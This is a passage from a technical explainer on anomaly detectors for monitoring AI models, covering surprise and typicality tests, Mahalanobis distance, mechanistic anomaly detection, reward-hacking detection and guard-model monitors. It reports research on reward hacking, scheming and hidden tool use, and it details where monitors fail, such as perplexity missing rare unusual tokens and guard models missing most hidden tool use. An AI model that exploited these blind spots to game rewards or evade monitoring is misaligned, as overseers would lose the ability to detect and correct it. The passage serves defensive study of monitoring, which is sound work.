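Planted changes should also resemble the ones the auditor fears. Fine-tuning and compression affect almost every answer, so good results on TinyChange are weak evidence that an audit would catch a rare harm or a hidden trigger. For the folder assistant, the auditor could replace one in 1,000 of the reference's answers with a harmful action, run the audit with its planned number of requests, and repeat this many times to estimate the miss rate. The auditor could estimate the miss rate for "lost concern"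 in the same way, by removing nearly all the concerns from the reference's answers. Swapping plain answers for reworded ones would show whether the tolerance permits harmless changes.

The auditor also needs many runs in which the model has not changed. If 24 such runs produce no alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 12 percent. It takes 59 runs without an alarm to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent. *API-TAIL* simulates 4,000 audits for each honest endpoint by drawing repeatedly from stored answers, which takes little extra work once the answers are collected. The runs on an unchanged model should include different servers and times of day, because two samples from one machine may be more alike than two from an honest provider.

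## Flagging single unusual inputs and outputs

Drift scores and audits compare one large set of outputs with another. To stop a harmful action before it happens, a developer has to judge each prompt or output individually, and a single item has no frequency to compare. A detector therefore scores how unusual each item is relative to the reference, usually a collection of normal data or a model trained on it, and flags items that score above a threshold. Most of these scores correspond to a divergence and miss the same kinds of deviation that it does.

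### Surprise

The simplest score is surprise, −ln q(y), where q(y) is the probability the reference gives the item. In the folder example, the surprise is 0.51 nats for the plain answer, 1.20 for the reworded one, 2.30 for raising a concern and 13.8 for the harmful action. A threshold of 10 nats would flag every harmful action and nothing else. But no threshold on single outputs can detect "lost concern" or "rewording", because those models give the same common answers as the reference, only in different proportions.

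This success depends on sorting the answers into four kinds. Suppose the plain answer has a million equally likely wordings and the harmful action has only one. Scored separately, each plain wording has a surprise of 14.3 nats, more than the harmful action. Detectors that work on raw text face this problem constantly, because almost every long answer is improbable.

The link to KL appears when surprise is averaged over the outputs of some source p:

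average surprise = KL(p‖q) + entropy of p

The entropy of p is the average of −ln p(y) over the same outputs, and it measures how varied they are. Average surprise is the sum of this entropy and the KL divergence of p from the reference. Surprise alone cannot separate the two, so a source far from the reference can still score low if its outputs hardly vary.

If the reference is a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a surprise of 10.5 nats. A sequence with the expected ten tails has a surprise of 32.5 nats. But there are 17 trillion sequences with exactly ten tails, and they make up 13 percent of runs, while 100 heads comes up about once in 38,000 runs. Over 100 tosses, a coin that always lands heads has a KL divergence of 10.5 nats from the reference and an entropy of zero, so its tosses look less surprising than the reference's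 own. A language model stuck repeating one phrase may escape a detector that flags high surprise for the same reason.

### Why image models preferred foreign data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this failure in practice. They trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The average surprise was 3.46 bits per colour value for new CIFAR-10 pictures but only 2.39 for house numbers. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture. Two other types of model behaved the same way. When a model was trained on house numbers instead, the average surprise was not lower for CIFAR-10 pictures.

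Training such a model minimises the KL from the data to the model, which is an average over the training data and says little about the model's values elsewhere. In a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the result by the lower variance of the house-number pictures. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) likewise notes that the foreign data with high scores tend to be "simpler" than the training data. (OOD, for out-of-distribution, describes data unlike the training data.)

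A better model would not necessarily solve the problem. For continuous data, a model gives each item a density, which is probability per unit of volume. If a change of coordinates stretches a region to twice its volume, the density there halves, although the data are the same. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of the items by density, even when the model is perfect.

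One example is a picture in which nearly all the pixels are shades of black and about one in 1,000 is white. People would call the white pixels the anomalies, but a density detector would instead flag a few pixels of one particular dark grey. It would not single out the white pixels because the black ones are spread over 1,000 times as much of the colour space, which gives both groups the same density.

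KL and the other f-divergences avoid this problem because they use ratios of densities, in which the stretching cancels out. Text has probabilities instead of densities, so the argument doesn't apply directly. But Le Lan and Dinh note that arbitrary choices, such as how to split text into tokens, can have a similar effect, as the million wordings of the plain answer did.

### Likelihood ratios and typicality tests

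One response to these failures was to score items by a likelihood ratio,

ln[b(y)/q(y)]

where b is a background distribution that represents anomalies. The average of this score over outputs of the background is KL(b‖q). Stretching the coordinates doesn't change it, but the developer has to guess what anomalies look like. For language models, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that compares a pre-trained model with its fine-tuned version. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, object that this takes a lot of computation and assumes that the pre-trained model covers all anomalies.

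Another response was to flag items whose surprise is too low as well as too high. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, do this in four steps:

1. Calculate the average surprise of the training data, which estimates the reference's entropy.
2. Draw many batches from separate normal data, and record how far each batch's average surprise is from that value.
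3. Set the threshold so that 99 percent of these gaps fall below it.
4. Flag a new batch if its gap is larger. A batch can be a single item.

The table applies the scores to three sequences of 100 tosses, with two backgrounds for the likelihood ratio. All values are in nats.

| Sequence | Surprise | Gap from average surprise | Ratio, background 99% heads | Ratio, background 50% heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
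| 100 heads | 10.5 | 22.0 | 9.5 | −58.8 |
| 10 tails, then 90 heads | 32.5 | 0 | −14.4 | −36.8 |
| 50 heads and 50 tails | 120.4 | 87.9 | −110.4 | 51.1 |

The typicality test can flag 100 heads, which surprise alone ranks as the most normal sequence possible. The likelihood ratio flags it only if the background favours heads even more than the reference does. If the background is a fair coin, the likelihood ratio also ranks 100 heads as the most normal sequence. None of the scores flags ten tails followed by 90 heads, because they all depend only on the number of tails, not their order.

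A typicality test can also detect missing behaviour in a batch. The folder assistant's responses average 0.90 nats of surprise for the reference and 0.72 for "lost concern". With 100 responses, that gap is about three standard errors. A detector that flags only high surprise would score the "lost concern" batch as less unusual than the reference.

Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss a source if all of its typical outputs are also typical of the reference. They also found that how well the test worked on the same pair of datasets varied greatly between models. Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies to this test too, because in some coordinates every item has the same density, so none is atypical.

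### Distances between activations

Many newer detectors measure how far an item's activations, or an embedding of its text, lie from those of normal items. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) had already recommended checking complicated image models against a simple bell-curve distribution, and the most common activation detector is built on one. Mahalanobis distance measures each departure from the mean in standard deviations:

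Mahalanobis² = Σ (xᵢ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ²

Here i indexes uncorrelated directions in activation space, xᵢ is the item's position along direction i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference data along that direction. Under the fitted bell curve, surprise is half this squared distance plus a constant, so the two scores rank items identically.

The formula d²/2, given earlier for the KL between two bell curves with the same spread, also holds in many dimensions if d is the Mahalanobis distance between the means. Wasserstein-2 is a version of Wasserstein distance that squares the distance of each move and takes the square root of the total. For these bell curves, it equals the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the means.

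| Change in the mean | Standard deviations | KL (nats) | Wasserstein-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit where the standard deviation is 10 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 1 unit where it is 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 1 |
| 20 units where it is 10 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.5 units where it is 0.1 | 5 | 12.5 | 0.5 |

Plain distance tends to miss small moves in directions where normal items hardly differ, as in the last row, because ordinary variation in other directions is much larger. Mahalanobis distance tends to miss large moves in directions where normal items already vary widely, as in the third row. For example, if activations vary mostly by topic, a dangerous topic may be well within the normal range.

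Mahalanobis distance can also miss an item that is unusual in only one direction among many. With 1,024 dimensions and bell-curve data, the squared distance of a normal item averages 1,024 and has a standard deviation of 45. A departure of five standard deviations in one direction adds only 25, which is easily lost in that variation. As in the example of the 100 heads, an item exactly at the mean has a distance of zero and never triggers an alarm, although no normal item is close to it.

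If there are fewer reference items than dimensions, some directions have an estimated standard deviation of zero. Any move along those directions has an infinite Mahalanobis distance, just as an output with zero probability under the reference gets an infinite score. Leaving those directions out avoids the infinity but hides any anomaly in them.

Ganguly and colleagues compared the two distances on embeddings of 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. Mahalanobis distance separated toxic from safe texts with an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for plain distance. Their full detector instead compares each text with its nearest neighbours in three embedding spaces and learns only from safe examples. When set to catch 95 percent of the offensive texts in the OffensEval benchmark, it flagged 2.0 percent of safe texts, compared with 75.2 percent for the best existing safety model.

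That comparison probably overstates the detector's performance. The safe texts were instructions to AI assistants, while OffensEval consists of tweets, so a detector could separate the two by style without recognising anything offensive. Better evidence comes from OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that look harmful. The detector cut false refusals on it by 75 percent compared with traditional methods.

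### Unusual processing behind ordinary answers

Mechanistic anomaly detection uses a model's internal activity to flag answers it may have produced in an unusual way, even if they look fine. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. The detectors learned from easy questions in the correct mode and were then tested on harder questions in both modes, with names they had not seen.

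Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama, but results varied widely between tasks. Averaged across all detectors, the AUC for Llama was 0.93 on addition but about chance on judging sentiment (0.53) and comparing city populations (0.49). Llama had learned the faulty rule on all three tasks, so a failure to learn it does not explain the low scores.

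Switching to another detector rarely helped. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbour method and at 0.99 with those of a method that counts newly active internal features. Detectors that estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but did worse overall. Also giving the detectors unlabelled test data helped more. One method, which looks for directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data, reached 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. In deployment, however, this would require collecting possible anomalies before detecting them.

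It is also unclear what the detectors responded to. In an earlier version of the test, all correct-mode prompts used the same name, and detection became harder on most tasks when Johnston and colleagues added more names. Mahalanobis distance worked about as well for Mistral on questions where both modes give the same answer (0.828) as on those where they differ (0.790). A detector of faulty reasoning should produce this result, but so would one that had only learned to recognise the kind of name. The researchers conclude that the methods may be useful when little is at stake but need to improve before anyone relies on them for serious risks.

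### Reward hacking in a reward model's activations

As "rare harm" showed, a harmful change can have almost no effect on average KL. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that a model can exploit a rare flaw in the reward with similarly little effect on the average, and describes a move towards detection inside the reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does this with a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers. Its training penalises any information in those numbers that doesn't help predict people's preferences.

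The reference is a set of answers from the model before reinforcement learning. For each answer from the trained model, the method calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance from the reference answers and compares it with a chi-squared distribution. It flags an answer if less than 1 percent of normal answers would be at least that far away. With 128 dimensions, the cut-off is a distance of about 13, while normal answers average about 11. The share of flagged answers measures how severe the hacking is, and should be about 1 percent if nothing has changed.

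Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label answers as hacked if they were very repetitive, overcautious or off-topic. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the hacked answers were much further from the reference than the trained model's other answers. The share of flagged answers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Stopping training at that point gave better answers than a KL penalty did, according to GPT-4. On the data used to compare distances, only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked answers. With plain distance the two groups overlapped heavily, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all answers.

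The result depends on the compressed representation, since outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to hacking. The method could also miss a harm that the people giving preferences never noticed, because compression may leave no trace of it in the 128 numbers. The hacks that GPT-4 looked for are easy to see in the text, so the experiments don't show whether the method would catch subtler ones. An earlier paper, *InfoRM* (2024), measured the same outliers with an index of how far they lie from the main cluster.

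*IR³* (2026) searches for individual internal features that contribute to hacking and reports an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 and a precision of over 90 percent, meaning more than nine in ten flagged answers were hacked. But precision depends on how common hacking is in the test. A detector that catches 90 percent of hacks and wrongly flags 10 percent of other answers has a precision of 90 percent if half of all answers are hacked, but less than 1 percent if one in 1,000 is.

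*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) instead compares each attempt at a programming task with the model's other attempts at the same task, and looks for the one that differs from the rest. This keeps differences between tasks from affecting the comparison. But if the model cheats in most of its attempts, an honest attempt becomes the outlier.

### Adding anomaly detection to a safety classifier

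Developers often monitor a deployed system with a guard model, a classifier trained on safe and unsafe conversations. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether anomaly detectors catch failures of kinds missing from the classifier's training data. They trained their own guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, then tested them on those seven. One detector used perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise per token, and another used Mahalanobis distance on the guard model's activations.

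The table gives the percentage of conversations flagged by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B. The thresholds are set to flag 1 percent of familiar safe conversations. The last column covers harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

| Monitor | Jailbreaks | Hidden tool use | Insecure code | Scheming | Average of seven | Harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 46.3 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 31.3 | 0.0 |
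| With perplexity | 61.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 45.7 | 36.3 | 10.9 |
| With Mahalanobis | 64.7 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 47.7 | 38.1 | 98.4 |
| With both | 70.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 51.4 | 39.2 | 97.8 |

(The paper's own averages, from 38.8 to 45.7, are higher because they include a familiar kind of unsafe conversation.)

Adding both detectors raises the average by about eight points. In another model family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with anomaly detection did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter guard model without it. Still, all four monitors in the table missed more than 90 percent of the hidden tool use and nearly all of the insecure code.

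Perplexity averages over all tokens, so like a per-token KL it barely reflects the few unusual tokens in hidden tool use. It works better on sycophancy, where flattering language affects many tokens. Mahalanobis distance helps most where activations lie far from the line along which the guard model separates safe from unsafe conversations. Feng and colleagues suggest that a guard model can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training data, in which case even a very unusual conversation may have ordinary activations.

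The Swahili column shows that Mahalanobis distance can cause many false alarms. The guard model alone flagged none of these harmless conversations, but the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4 percent. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut that rate to 7.6 percent without lowering the average detection rate. This fix takes little work once someone has checked that the flagged conversations are harmless. But it also makes Swahili count as normal, so the detector can no longer use the language to flag a harmful conversation, and the guard model has to detect the harm itself.
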